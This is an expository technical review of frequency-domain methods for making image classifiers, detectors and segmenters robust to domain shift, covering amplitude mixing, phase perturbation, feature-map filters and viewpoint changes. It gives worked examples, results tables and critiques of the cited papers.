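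Networks may depend on amplitude more than people do. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) trained convolutional networks on combinations of amplitude and phase from low, middle and high frequencies. The networks did best with both, and the results varied more without amplitude than without phase. This suggests that ordinary training makes networks favour amplitude, although the paper presents this as an assumption. As a remedy, it combines the phase of one image with the amplitude of another.

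### Exchanging amplitudes step by step

The method takes the Fourier transform of two images, usually one colour channel at a time. It replaces the first image's amplitudes with those of the second, or with a mixture of the two, and keeps the first image's phases. The inverse transform then produces a new image, which is given the first image's label.

The row (5, 5, 1, 1) has Fourier coefficients 12, 4 − 4i, 0 and 4 + 4i. A second row, (4, 6, 6, 4), has amplitudes 20, 2.83, 0 and 2.83. Combining these amplitudes with the first row's phases gives the coefficients 20, 2 − 2i, 0 and 2 + 2i, which transform back to (6, 6, 4, 4). The first row's step stays between the second and third samples, although the second row is brightest in the middle. The average rises from 3 to 5, and the height of the step falls from 4 to 2. Averaging the two rows' amplitudes and keeping the first row's phases gives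 (5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 2.5).

The new row has the same mean and standard deviation as the second row. This always happens when all the amplitudes come from the second image, because the first amplitude determines the mean and the others together determine the standard deviation. A full swap therefore transfers brightness, contrast, and how the contrast is divided between coarse and fine detail.

Changing the amplitudes can also damage the image. Suppose the second row also has a fine ripple, so that it reads (5, 5, 7, 3) and its amplitudes are 20, 2.83, 4 and 2.83. The first row has no such ripple and so no phase for it, and software typically sets that phase to zero. Giving the first row the second row's amplitudes then produces (7, 5, 5, 3), in which the step between the second and third samples has disappeared. An edge depends on the strengths of the waves as well as their positions, so an image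 can lose some of its structure even if it keeps all its phases.

### FDA and FACT

Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, limit such damage by swapping only the low frequencies. With A for amplitude, P for phase and F⁻¹ for the inverse transform, a source image xₛ and a target image xₜ give

x_new = F⁻¹(M·A(xₜ) + (1 − M)·A(xₛ), P(xₛ)),

where the mask M is 1 for slow waves and 0 for the rest. A number β sets the size of the mask. Larger values make the result look more like the target domain but add visible artifacts, so Yang and Soatto kept β at or below 0.15.

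Their task was semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel. Objects had to stay in place because the original image's labels were reused for the altered image. They trained on 24,966 labelled street scenes from a video game, after replacing the scenes' low-frequency amplitudes with those of unlabelled photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset of real street scenes. They tested on 500 other Cityscapes photographs. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is calculated for each class and then averaged. For each class, it is the number of pixels given that label in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number given that label in at least one of them.

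Training on the swapped images alone gave a score of 44.6, compared with 42.7 for CyCADA, an earlier method that trains one network to translate images between domains and another to tell the domains apart. The best version of FDA scored 50.5, but it also used an entropy penalty on the real photographs, two rounds of training on the networks' own confident predictions, and an average over three networks. The results don't include a network trained on the unaltered game images, so they don't show how much the swap itself helped.

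FDA needs images from the target domain, which domain generalization rules out. FACT, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead mixes amplitudes between two training images:

A_mix = (1 − λ)·A(x) + λ·A(x′),

where λ is random and can reach 1 on PACS. They give a short derivation of why this should help. If altering the amplitudes makes a feature vary while the label stays fixed, the expected loss grows with the weight that the classifier gives that feature, so training reduces the weight.

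FACT also uses a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first network's. It trains the first network to match its prediction for the altered image to the teacher's prediction for the original, and its prediction for the original to the teacher's prediction for the altered image. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on each PACS domain after training on the other three.

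| | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.6 | 76.8 | 95.9 | 69.5 | 79.9 |
| Amplitude mixing only | 83.9 | 77.0 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 83.4 |
| Consistency only | 82.7 | 78.1 | 95.4 | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| Both (FACT) | 85.4 | 78.4 | 95.2 | 79.2 | 84.5 |

Amplitude mixing alone gave about the same average as MixStyle did in its original experiment, and nearly all of the gain was on art and sketches. Consistency training without changing the amplitudes accounted for 2.8 points of the full method's 4.6-point gain. Mixing was slightly better than swapping, which gave 82.3% when only the low-frequency amplitudes were swapped and 82.8% when all of them were.

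With a ResNet-50, FACT raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. As with MixStyle, results on PACS depend heavily on the training setup. When Xu and colleagues reran the published code of a rival method, they got an average of 82.4%, not the reported 85.2%.

They also tested the phase assumption by training networks from scratch on phase-only images, made by setting all amplitudes to a constant. For 10 of the 12 pairs of different PACS domains, these networks transferred better than networks trained on the original images. The gain was 18.6 points for networks trained on cartoons and tested on sketches. Networks trained on amplitude-only images transferred worse for 11 of the 12 pairs.

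The result for phase-only images may have a simpler explanation. Making all amplitudes equal greatly strengthens the normally weak high frequencies, much as a high-pass filter does. Xu and colleagues found that phase-only images resemble the output of an edge detector, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean the same pattern). The networks had therefore trained on something like line drawings, which would help with sketches whether or not phase has a special role. Their transfer from cartoons to photographs became 11.5 points worse.

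### D-GAP and FOUND

FACT draws one λ for all frequencies of an image, even though a network may be sensitive to some and indifferent to others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, choose the amount of mixing separately for each frequency. They compute how strongly the training loss responds to a small change in each amplitude,

G = |∂L/∂A|,

and rescale the result to a mixing weight D. The new amplitude is (1 − D)·A(x) + D·A(x′), so the frequencies that matter most to the network change most. Because amplitude mixing can blur an image, they also blend in the pixels of the other image.

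The table gives results on images from new domains: animals photographed by automatic cameras at new locations, tumours in tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17), and galaxies seen through another telescope. The animal scores are F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications, and the others are accuracy in percent.

| | Animals | Tumours | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 31.2 | 91.4 | 54.3 |
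| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 68.2 |
| Amplitudes only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 77.9 |
| Both, fixed low-frequency mask | 36.0 | 96.1 | 80.5 |
| Both, guided by the gradient (D-GAP) | 36.8 | 96.4 | 83.4 |

Mixing amplitudes helped on all three datasets, and using the gradient instead of a fixed mask added 0.3 to 2.9 points. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, used a random mixing ratio and reported similar leads over other methods, although the two papers compared against different sets of methods. The gradient also slows training. A training step took 90 milliseconds with D-GAP, 63 with FACT and 24 with ordinary training.

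The gradient is supposed to find domain-specific frequencies. If it does, two images of different classes from one domain should share more sensitive frequencies than two images of one class from different domains. They shared only slightly more. For the galaxies, the overlap between the most sensitive tenth of frequencies was 0.555 for the first kind of pair and 0.545 for the second.

D-GAP averaged 89.0% on PACS, compared with 87.9% for FACT, but D-GAP had access to unlabelled images from the test domain and FACT did not. It is also unclear which network D-GAP used. The paper names a ResNet-18, but its figures for ordinary training are the ones Xu and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50.

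Amplitude mixing can make a network perform worse if it affects every training image. In *FOUND*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained an object detector, which locates and names objects, on street scenes from clear days. They mixed amplitudes between these scenes and tested the detector in other conditions. The table gives mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100. The feature penalty pulls the features of objects from the same class towards a common direction.

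| | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 51.3 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 |
| Every image mixed | 51.7 | 35.9 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 33.2 |
| Every image mixed, feature penalty | 52.2 | 36.0 | 33.4 | 18.3 | 35.2 |
| Half the images mixed, feature penalty | 53.5 | 39.1 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 38.9 |

Mixing the amplitude of every image lowered the score in fog by 5.3 points. This is surprising because fog mostly lowers contrast, a change that amplitude mixing should prepare a network for. FOUND attributes the drop to a collapse of the features, but the score on clear days rose slightly, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Mixing half the images restored the score in fog and raised it by 2.1 to 3.1 points in the other new conditions. Half mixing wasn't tested without the feature penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

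These gains are small compared with those from a stronger pretrained network. On the same benchmark, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.6 in fog and 43.4 in rain at night for a standard detector built on DINOv2.

### Domain information in the phase

If phase encoded only objects and layout, it should reveal little about an image's domain. In *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information*, Saito and Hotta (2025) tested this with 300 street scenes from a video game and 300 ImageNet photographs. They ran all 600 through a fixed pretrained transformer and found each image's nearest neighbour, the image with the most similar features. Their measure, domain independence, is the share of images whose nearest neighbour comes from the other dataset. It is 0 when the datasets form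 separate clusters and about 0.5 when they are thoroughly mixed.

About 114 of the 600 amplitude-only images had a neighbour from the other dataset (a score of 0.19), compared with about 60 of the phase-only images (0.10). By this measure, phase contains more domain information than amplitude.

The test has a serious weakness, because the two datasets differ in content as well as style. The game images show streets, while ImageNet shows many kinds of objects, such as goldfish and teapots. If phase carries information about objects and layout, it should be enough to distinguish streets from goldfish even if it carries none about style. A fairer test would use two sets of images with the same objects in similar arrangements, such as game scenes and photographs of comparable streets.

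Saito and Hotta also tested their own training method, which weakens the low frequencies of each training image by a random amount. They trained a segmentation network based on DINOv2 on game scenes and tested it on three sets of real street scenes. The network scored 64.2 mIoU without the method, 65.0 when the method changed only amplitudes, and 65.6 when it changed phases too. Weakening a phase means shrinking its angle, which moves the wave, so the full method slightly disturbs the coarse layout. The extra 0.6 points suggest that this does no harm, but Saito and Hotta don't report how much the scores varied between runs.

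The method doesn't help in all conditions. When Saito and Hotta trained on real daytime scenes instead, the score at night rose from 55.6 to 58.8, but the score in rain fell from 75.2 to 69.2. They suggest that the network came to depend on fine detail, which raindrops disturb.

### Changing the phase on purpose

*PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual method by keeping the amplitudes and altering the phases. The researchers convert each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, take the Fourier transform of the brightness channel, and add a small angle δ to each phase. As in ordinary adversarial training, the method searches for the worst-case changes within a fixed limit, in this case using five steps. A mask concentrates the changes on the frequencies to which the loss is most sensitive. The network then trains on the original and the altered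 image with equal weight.

Changing the phase of the second Fourier coefficient of the row (5, 5, 1, 1) by 0.2 radians, and that of the fourth by −0.2 radians, gives roughly (5.4, 4.6, 0.6, 1.4). The step remains, but the flat parts on either side now slope. In a picture, where every wave moves by a different amount, outlines and textures warp slightly.

The main test used tissue slides from the five hospitals in Camelyon17. Models trained only on slides from the third hospital averaged 52.1% accuracy on the other four with ordinary training and 74.3% with PhaseAT. Ordinary training was only slightly better than guessing between tumour and no tumour, which would give about 50%. RAS⁴DG, a method that randomises amplitudes, reached 72.1%. After training on slides from the fifth hospital instead, PhaseAT scored 58.6%, about the same as the best rival.

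When networks were trained on images from four hospitals and tested on the fifth, accuracy averaged 77.9% with ordinary training, 81.6% with RAS⁴DG and 85.7% with PhaseAT. Random phase changes gave 81.9%, about half of PhaseAT's gain, without adversarial search. Adversarial changes to the amplitudes instead of the phases gave no gain (77.9%). These networks started from random weights. With a network already trained on ImageNet, PhaseAT raised the average only from 90.7% to 91.7%, and accuracy on one hospital fell from 92.6% to 86.9%.

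PhaseAT's success is compatible with the view that phase carries an image's content. Without the mask, average accuracy fell to 56.5%, as expected if large phase changes destroy information the network needs. Small phase changes are more like slight deformations, which can occur in tissue without changing the diagnosis. However, the results count against the stronger claim that a network should treat phase as fixed and learn to ignore only amplitude.

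### What a change of amplitude cannot imitate

Replacing an image's Fourier amplitudes while keeping its phases multiplies each nonzero Fourier coefficient by a positive number. The operation is therefore a filter, which changes every part of the image in the same way. It can weaken the fine grain throughout a photograph of a wooden chair, but it can't remove the grain from the seat and leave it on the floorboards. A sketch artist is more selective, drawing the outline and omitting the surfaces. A filter can't cleanly separate the outline from the grain because they share many frequencies.

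Amplitude mixing can help a network recognize sketches without producing sketches for training. A network that has learned to give less weight to contrast and surface detail is less affected when a sketch leaves them out. This could explain why sketches gained the most from amplitude mixing in the PACS results.

Changes of shape are a harder case because they move edges, which changes the phase. A cartoon elephant with an enormous head, for example, has its edges in different places from a real one. Changing the amplitude also can't supply surfaces that are visible only from a new viewpoint. Xu and colleagues tested FACT on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects whose four domains differ in both viewpoint and style. Average accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, from 64.7% to 66.6%, and the gain could come entirely from the differences in style.

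Amplitude can also contain information needed to identify the correct label. Two fabrics that differ only in thread spacing have their strongest amplitudes at different frequencies, so a full swap would give an image of one fabric the main evidence for the other while keeping the old label. Swapping the amplitudes of each colour channel also changes the colour balance, which can remove useful information. Saito and Hotta point out that grass and pavement have similar shapes in street scenes and that colour distinguishes them. When they added FACT's amplitude mixing to their DINOv2 network, the average score fell from 64.2 to 63.2 mIoU. They suspect that the altered colours caused the drop, but all the training images came from one game, so mixing could add little variety in any case.

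## Filtering features inside the network

Amplitude mixing changes the training images, but researchers can also filter the feature maps that the network computes from them. Spatial frequency means something different in a feature map than in a photograph. A zebra's coat is full of high frequencies in a photograph, but a feature map that responds to stripes has large values over the whole coat and small values elsewhere, so the coat becomes a single broad patch made up mostly of low frequencies.

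Two filters applied to features inside a network both improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, even though one mostly weakens high feature frequencies and the other removes low ones. The network learns the first filter during training, while researchers fix the second in advance.

### A learned filter

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Frequency Filtering for Domain Generalization*, let the network choose which frequencies to weaken. Their module takes the Fourier transform F of a layer's feature maps X, multiplies each frequency by a weight and transforms the result back:

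X′ = F⁻¹(M · F(X)).

The mask M holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency. To compute it, the module takes the average and the maximum over all the maps at each frequency, then passes these two grids through a small convolution. All the filtered maps in a layer share the mask, but each image gets its own.

The row (6, 4, 2, 0) is a step with a fine ripple on top, and its Fourier coefficients are 12, 4 − 4i, 4 and 4 + 4i. If the mask is (1, 1, 0.25, 1), the third coefficient falls from 4 to 1 and the row becomes (5.25, 4.75, 1.25, 0.75). The ripple shrinks to a quarter of its height, and the step does not change. For another image, the mask might leave the ripple unchanged.

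Changing one frequency alters the whole feature map, so a network that works only with frequencies tends to lose local detail. Lin and colleagues therefore filter half of the maps and process the other half with ordinary convolutions, a design they took from an earlier network, Fast Fourier Convolution. They also add the domain classifier from domain-adversarial training.

One test was person re-identification, which means finding other pictures of the same person. The networks were ResNet-50s trained on three collections of pedestrian images and tested on another. The table gives mean average precision out of 100, which is higher when the correct pictures rank near the top of the search results.

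| | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 59.4 | 30.3 | 18.0 |
| Fast Fourier Convolution, no filter | 66.2 | 35.8 | 19.4 |
| Filter on all maps | 64.2 | 29.3 | 17.6 |
| Filter on half, one mask for all images | 68.6 | 37.0 | 20.8 |
| Filter on half, a mask for each image | 71.1 | 41.3 | 25.1 |

Adding the filter improved Fast Fourier Convolution by five to six points. With all the maps filtered, the network did slightly worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on two of the three collections, so the unfiltered half matters. A control experiment that weighted positions in the map instead of frequencies gained less than a point over Fast Fourier Convolution, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come merely from adding a learned mask.

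On OfficeHome, the filter raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy from 60.5% to 67.6%, compared with 65.5% for MixStyle. But the baseline was low, about four points below the one Xu and colleagues used when they tested FACT on the same dataset. The filtered network also started out stronger, because the team first trained it on ImageNet, where it scored 72.3% and an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 69.8%.

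### A fixed filter

The Deep Edge Filter has nothing to learn. Lee, Lee and Kwak (2025), in *Deep Edge Filter*, subtract from a feature map h a smoothed copy of itself:

F_edge(h) = h − LPF(h),

where LPF is a low-pass filter, by default the mean of each value and its neighbours. The result is a high-pass filter, as in classical edge detection.

For the row (2, 2, 2, 8, 2, 2, 2) and a window of three values, the local means are (2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2). Subtracting them from the row gives (0, 0, −2, 4, −2, 0, 0), so the isolated peak remains and the flat stretches become zero. Where a neighbour is missing at either end, the filter uses a mirror image of the row.

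Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the filter's output, because the local means rise by that amount too, but doubling every value doubles the output. Instance normalization removes both uniform offsets and changes of scale.

A high-pass filter applied to a feature map removes the interior of broad patches. If a map that responds to stripes reads (0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 0, 0) across a zebra, the filtered output is (0, −2, 2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0), which is nonzero only around the edges of the coat. Filtering features this way can therefore remove evidence of a fine texture while keeping the outline of the textured area, whereas a high-pass filter on the photograph would keep the stripes.

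Lee and colleagues put the filter in a single layer, because networks with several filters lost too much information to train properly. The window is a square in convolutional networks, while in transformers it runs along the sequence of tokens, the vectors that represent image patches. The team treats the local mean as a constant when computing gradients, so training adjusts the earlier layers as if the mean didn't depend on them.

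### Results on corrupted images and sketches

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks trained on clean images with and without the filter and tested on corrupted images at the highest severity. WideResNet is a wider variant of ResNet, and ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer that splits an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | Corrupted, no filter | Corrupted, filter |
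|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.8 | 65.4 | 26.2 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet200 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 60.8 | 68.1 |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet200 | 83.4 | 93.1 | 27.5 | 29.4 |

The WideResNet gained 8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 10 on CIFAR-100-C, but the second gain came with a 4.4-point drop on clean images. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-18 had very low accuracy under corruption with or without the filter. The clean accuracy of 93.1% for the last network is probably a misprint, since Lee and colleagues write that the filter reduced accuracy on clean images.

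The WideResNet was also a weak baseline. In the TENT experiments, a network with no filter and no adaptation classified 59.2% of the CIFAR-10-C images correctly at the same severity, slightly more than the filtered WideResNet did. Some of the filter's benefit may therefore disappear with better training. NORM, which adapts the network to the test images, helped much more than filtering. It raised the unfiltered WideResNet's accuracy from 49.6% to 73.8% on CIFAR-10-C. The filter added only 1.5 points to that, and 3.1 points to NORM's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. The gains may overlap because both methods partly correct the same problem, a corruption that raises or lowers a whole feature map.

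The team used OpenCLIP to test the filter on changes of style, which are a different challenge from corruption. They averaged the model's features over a few examples of each class from one domain, then assigned each image from another domain to the class with the most similar average. On PACS, the filter raised accuracy from 59.07% to 63.22% when going from photographs to sketches, and from 54.31% to 60.12% in the other direction. On DomainNet, which has far more classes, accuracy rose only from 24.79% to 25.00% for photographs to sketches and from 39.23% to 39.53% in reverse. If the results for the filter without retraining held up, they would be valuable for models that are too expensive to retrain.

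### Layer, window and type of filter

The filter helped most when placed after the first of the WideResNet's three blocks, where all four window sizes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 4.1 to 9.6 points. After the initial convolution or the second block, it changed accuracy by −1.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy across five runs of the unfiltered network had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so only the larger gains after the first block clearly exceed chance variation.

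For ViT-B/32, ten of the 20 combinations of layer and window raised accuracy and ten lowered it. A window of three tokens after the third block lowered accuracy by 21.4 points. The result in the main table comes from the best combination. Unfiltered runs of this network had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so even if the filter had no effect, the best of 20 runs would typically beat the average by four or five points. The gain of seven points is larger than that, but choosing the best of 20 results could account for much of it.

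It's also doubtful that the filter removes low spatial frequencies in this network, so edge detection probably doesn't explain the improvement. A standard ViT-B/32 has a class token followed by 49 patch tokens, and it determines the label from the class token alone. The best-performing filter covers five tokens and comes after the last block, so it can affect the label only by changing the class token. If the filter runs over the whole sequence and mirrors the tokens at the start, it replaces the class token with 0.8 times itself minus 0.4 times each of the first two patch tokens, which represent the top left corner of the image.

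Lee and colleagues also replaced the mean with other low-pass filters. With a median, the WideResNet gained 10.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and the ViT 6.4. With a Gaussian, a weighted average in which nearer neighbours count more, the WideResNet gained 8.0 points but the ViT lost 4.5. They suggest that the ViT did worse because they left the Gaussian's width at its default.

To rule out an effect of the extra computation, the team replaced the filter with a trainable convolution of the same window size. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell to 46.9%, below the 49.6% of the network with no added layer. The trainable convolution could have learned to subtract the local mean, because that operation is a weighted sum of neighbouring values. It apparently didn't, probably because the training images were clean and the subtraction slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. This is a good argument for fixing the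 filter by hand, provided the filter suits the shift.

### Do low feature frequencies hold domain bias?

Lee and colleagues chose a high-pass filter because of a hypothesis about where networks store information. They write a feature as a sum,

h = h_sem + h_dom,

where h_sem carries what the task needs, such as object boundaries, and h_dom carries peculiarities of the domain, such as illumination, resolution and background texture. They assume that h_dom lies mostly in the low frequencies. If so, LPF(h) is close to h_dom, and subtracting it leaves h_sem.

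Their main argument is that methods such as NORM improve accuracy by replacing the means and variances of feature maps, which suggests that these statistics contain domain information. This supports only part of the hypothesis, because only the mean belongs purely to the low frequencies. The filter removes a change in the mean but not a change of scale, as the doubled row showed.

They also tested the filters on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, adding each one after the last block and training only a new classifier for CIFAR-100. Validation accuracy was 21.0% without a filter, 21.4% with the edge filter and 17.4% with a low-pass filter. The 0.4-point gain is weak evidence that the edge filter helps, and the training and test images came from the same domain, so the experiment doesn't test robustness to a change of domain. A standard ResNet-18 averages each feature map over all positions after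 the last block. Once the edge filter has subtracted the local means, this average depends only on differences near the border, so it's unclear what information the classifier would be using.

In another experiment, the team kept only the smoothed copy of the features instead of subtracting it. The WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 49.64% to 39.69%. The results for the other networks contain an error in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version. The paper lists the ViT's accuracy as 47.96%, a loss of 26.68 points, but its baseline of 60.84% implies a loss of 12.88. It lists a text classifier's accuracy as 57.56%, a loss of 3.28 points, but the baseline of 79.36% implies a loss of 21.80. The two accuracies were probably swapped, since 57.56 is exactly 3.28 below the ViT's baseline. Swapping them back gives a loss of 3.28 points for the ViT and 31.40 for the text classifier, which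 still doesn't match the printed 26.68.

Accuracy falls on all of these readings when a network loses its high feature frequencies, but the conclusion that Lee and colleagues draw doesn't follow. The fall shows that the high frequencies contain useful information. The low frequencies could contain useful information too, and the experiment doesn't measure how much they reveal about the domain. Lee and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would train classifiers to recognise the domain and the object from each frequency band of an ordinary network's features.

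The results for individual corruptions give some further evidence. The table shows how many points the filter added or took away.

| | WideResNet, CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet, CIFAR-100-C | ViT, CIFAR-10-C | ViT, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +24.3 | +15.1 | +5.7 | −3.3 |
| Impulse noise | +14.0 | +7.7 | +8.9 | −3.2 |
| Defocus blur | +8.5 | +9.6 | +18.3 | +4.6 |
| Glass blur | +10.3 | +20.9 | +4.6 | +0.9 |
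| Pixelation | −0.8 | +34.1 | +0.7 | −5.6 |
| Frost | +5.7 | +16.4 | +3.6 | +1.5 |
| Fog | −0.3 | −2.4 | +15.8 | +3.3 |
| Brightness | −0.5 | −5.2 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| Contrast | −0.7 | −2.2 | +5.3 | +1.9 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the WideResNet gained the most accuracy on pixelation, glass blur and frost, followed closely by Gaussian noise. It lost accuracy on brightness, fog and contrast, although fog and contrast mainly change an image's low frequencies, which the filter is meant to suppress.

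This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the filter acts on the frequencies of features. Pixel noise makes a detector of fine detail respond slightly everywhere, which raises its whole map, and the filter removes a uniform rise. Low contrast shrinks the detector's responses proportionally, and the filter doesn't correct this. The WideResNet's results on noise and contrast are therefore roughly what we would expect. The same reasoning doesn't explain why the ViT improved in fog on both datasets, but the ViT's filter acts on the last layer's tokens, which are far from any simple detector.

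The results count against the claim that the filter removes the effects of illumination in general. Brightness is the only corruption in the table on which the filter never helped. Filtering lowered the WideResNet's accuracy by 5.2 points on brightened CIFAR-100 images and by 4.4 on clean ones, so most of the drop on brightened images may not be specific to brightness. The drops on fog and contrast were smaller than the drop on clean images, but the unfiltered network was already much less accurate on those corruptions, which left less room for a drop. The pixelation results are harder to explain. With the same architecture and filter, accuracy rose by 34 points on CIFAR-100-C and fell slightly on CIFAR-10-C. Such a large difference between two similar datasets suggests that individual entries in the table depend heavily on the training run.

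When Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies from texture-driven images, rather than features, accuracy rose in fog, but under Gaussian blur it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, because the network had come to rely on details that blur destroys. The WideResNet with filtered features showed nearly the reverse, with gains under blur and none in fog. Ranabhat and colleagues assume that an image's high frequencies hold texture and its low ones hold shape. The Deep Edge Filter's assumption seems to contradict this, but it concerns the frequencies of features, so both could be true.

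*Family Matters* (2025) compared masking different frequencies while a network adapts to test data. The networks adapted to ten corruptions and were then tested on five new ones without further updates. Masking high frequencies during adaptation reduced accuracy to near chance on all five. Networks adapted with low frequencies masked performed better than networks without adaptation, and masking whole patches worked better still. High frequencies therefore mattered more for adaptation, but this result also provides little evidence about which frequencies identify a domain.

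The evidence from the learned filter is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues found that their masks consistently favoured relatively low feature frequencies and suppressed relatively high ones. Their training penalised features that reveal the domain, so the masks should have weakened the low frequencies if domain information were concentrated there. The comparison isn't exact, because their masks act on half of the maps and their networks also learned from several domains at once.

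Both filters may work because a network can adapt to whichever one it is trained with. With a high-pass filter, the earlier layers can learn to represent useful information as fast variation, which the filter lets through, and with a low-pass filter they can use slow variation instead. If so, a filter's success shows little about where domain information is found in an ordinary network. The OpenCLIP experiment largely avoids this problem because the model had learned its features before the filter was added, but the gains on DomainNet were negligible.

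### Filtering visual tokens in vision-language models

A vision-language model represents an image as a grid of visual tokens and passes them to a language model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs for this step, all trained on the same data. The in-context design places the visual tokens in the input sequence with the text, and every layer updates them. In the two layer-wise designs, the language model's layers receive image features directly from the vision encoder, and the visual tokens never exchange information with one another inside the language model.

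The in-context models did best overall, with the widest margins on video and on reading text in images. To look for a reason, the researchers compared the amplitudes of the highest and lowest frequencies in the Fourier transform of the visual tokens at each layer. High frequencies were relatively stronger in the in-context model, especially when its input was a document or chart rather than an ordinary photograph. The layer-wise models showed no such difference between inputs. The high frequencies weakened sharply in the in-context model's last few layers.

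The team then removed frequencies above 90% of the maximum from the visual tokens. They filtered one quarter of the language model's depth at a time, without retraining. The in-context models lost the most accuracy, mainly on text and charts and mainly when the filter was in the middle layers. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell little. One layer-wise design lost much less accuracy than the in-context models, and the other was nearly unaffected.

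A likely explanation is that letters and digits depend on sharp differences between neighbouring tokens, which a low-pass filter smooths away. This fits Lee and colleagues' claim that high feature frequencies carry information the task needs. It also suggests that a filter like the one Lin and colleagues' networks learned for recognising pedestrians could make a model worse at reading text.

The comparison between designs is less reliable than the comparison between tasks. In an in-context model, each layer works on the tokens that the previous layer produced, so filtering them once affects every later layer. In a layer-wise model, the later layers get unfiltered features from the encoder. The in-context models may therefore have lost more accuracy partly because the filtering affected more of their layers. This difference can't explain why the same filter in the same model harmed chart reading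 much more than answers about general knowledge.

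## How recognition fails when the viewpoint changes

Style augmentation, amplitude mixing and feature filters all rework information already in an image, but a change of viewpoint also hides some parts of an object, reveals others and changes its outline.

### Rotation in the image, rotation in depth and camera movement

In-plane rotation turns the flat picture. Each pixel's new position depends only on its old position and the angle, so turning the picture back restores it, except for any cropped corners. Rotation in depth turns the object itself, like a chair on a turntable, and a pixel's old position and the angle are not enough to determine where it goes.

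To see why, measure positions on the chair from its centre, with x pointing right and z pointing towards the camera, and ignore perspective. Turning the chair by an angle θ about its vertical axis moves a point to the horizontal position

x′ = x·cos θ + z·sin θ.

Suppose a point on the front edge of a chair's seat and a point on its backrest are both 10 cm to the right of the chair's centre, the first 20 cm in front of it and the second 20 cm behind. In a photograph taken from the front, they have the same horizontal position. After a 30° turn, the first is 18.7 cm to the right of the centre and the second is 1.3 cm to the left. A rule for moving pixels to match the new view would therefore need each point's depth, which a single photograph doesn't record.

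Moving the camera around a chair gives the same views of the chair as turning the chair, but it also changes the background. Rotating the camera in place is a simpler case, because a fixed warp of the pixels maps the picture taken before the rotation onto the one taken after, wherever the two overlap.

Some viewpoints are also more familiar than others. People often photograph chairs from the front or the side, for example, but rarely from below. A network can learn each of the common views separately, so it may recognise all of them without having features that are invariant to rotation in general.

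### Objects in unusual poses

In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of objects in unusual poses over background pictures. Two ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, misclassified most of the poses, according to *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023). ViewFool, which Dong, Ruan and colleagues published in 2022, searches for the views that make a model perform worst. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a technique for generating adversarial viewpoints. Such a search can show that bad viewpoints exist, but not how often a model would encounter them in ordinary use.

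Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on a fixed range of poses. They chose 17 objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly over 90% of the time when nearly upright. They rendered each object against three backgrounds and turned it about three axes, one at a time, which gave 27,540 images. Turning the objects lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with poses within 10° of upright. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, and the largest was 45.5 points.

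Most networks did only slightly better when the object turned within the image plane than when it turned in depth. Noisy Student, whose training had included rotated images, did very well when the whole picture turned but still made errors when the object turned in depth. For every network, accuracy under rotation in depth was lowest at 90°, where Noisy Student confused a tank with a shield.

The background also affected these results. The best networks did better when the scene turned with the object, whereas most of the weaker ones did better when the scene stayed upright. Abbas and Deny suggest that the weaker networks were using the scene as a cue, while the mismatch between a turned object and an upright scene made recognition harder for the stronger ones. Part of the loss in tests that turn only the object may therefore come from this mismatch.

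Errors also build up when several changes occur together. Rotating objects about all three axes and resizing them lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points. For most networks, accuracy with both changes was close to the product of the accuracies with each change alone. For example, a network that recognises 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones would recognise about 56% of objects with both changes.

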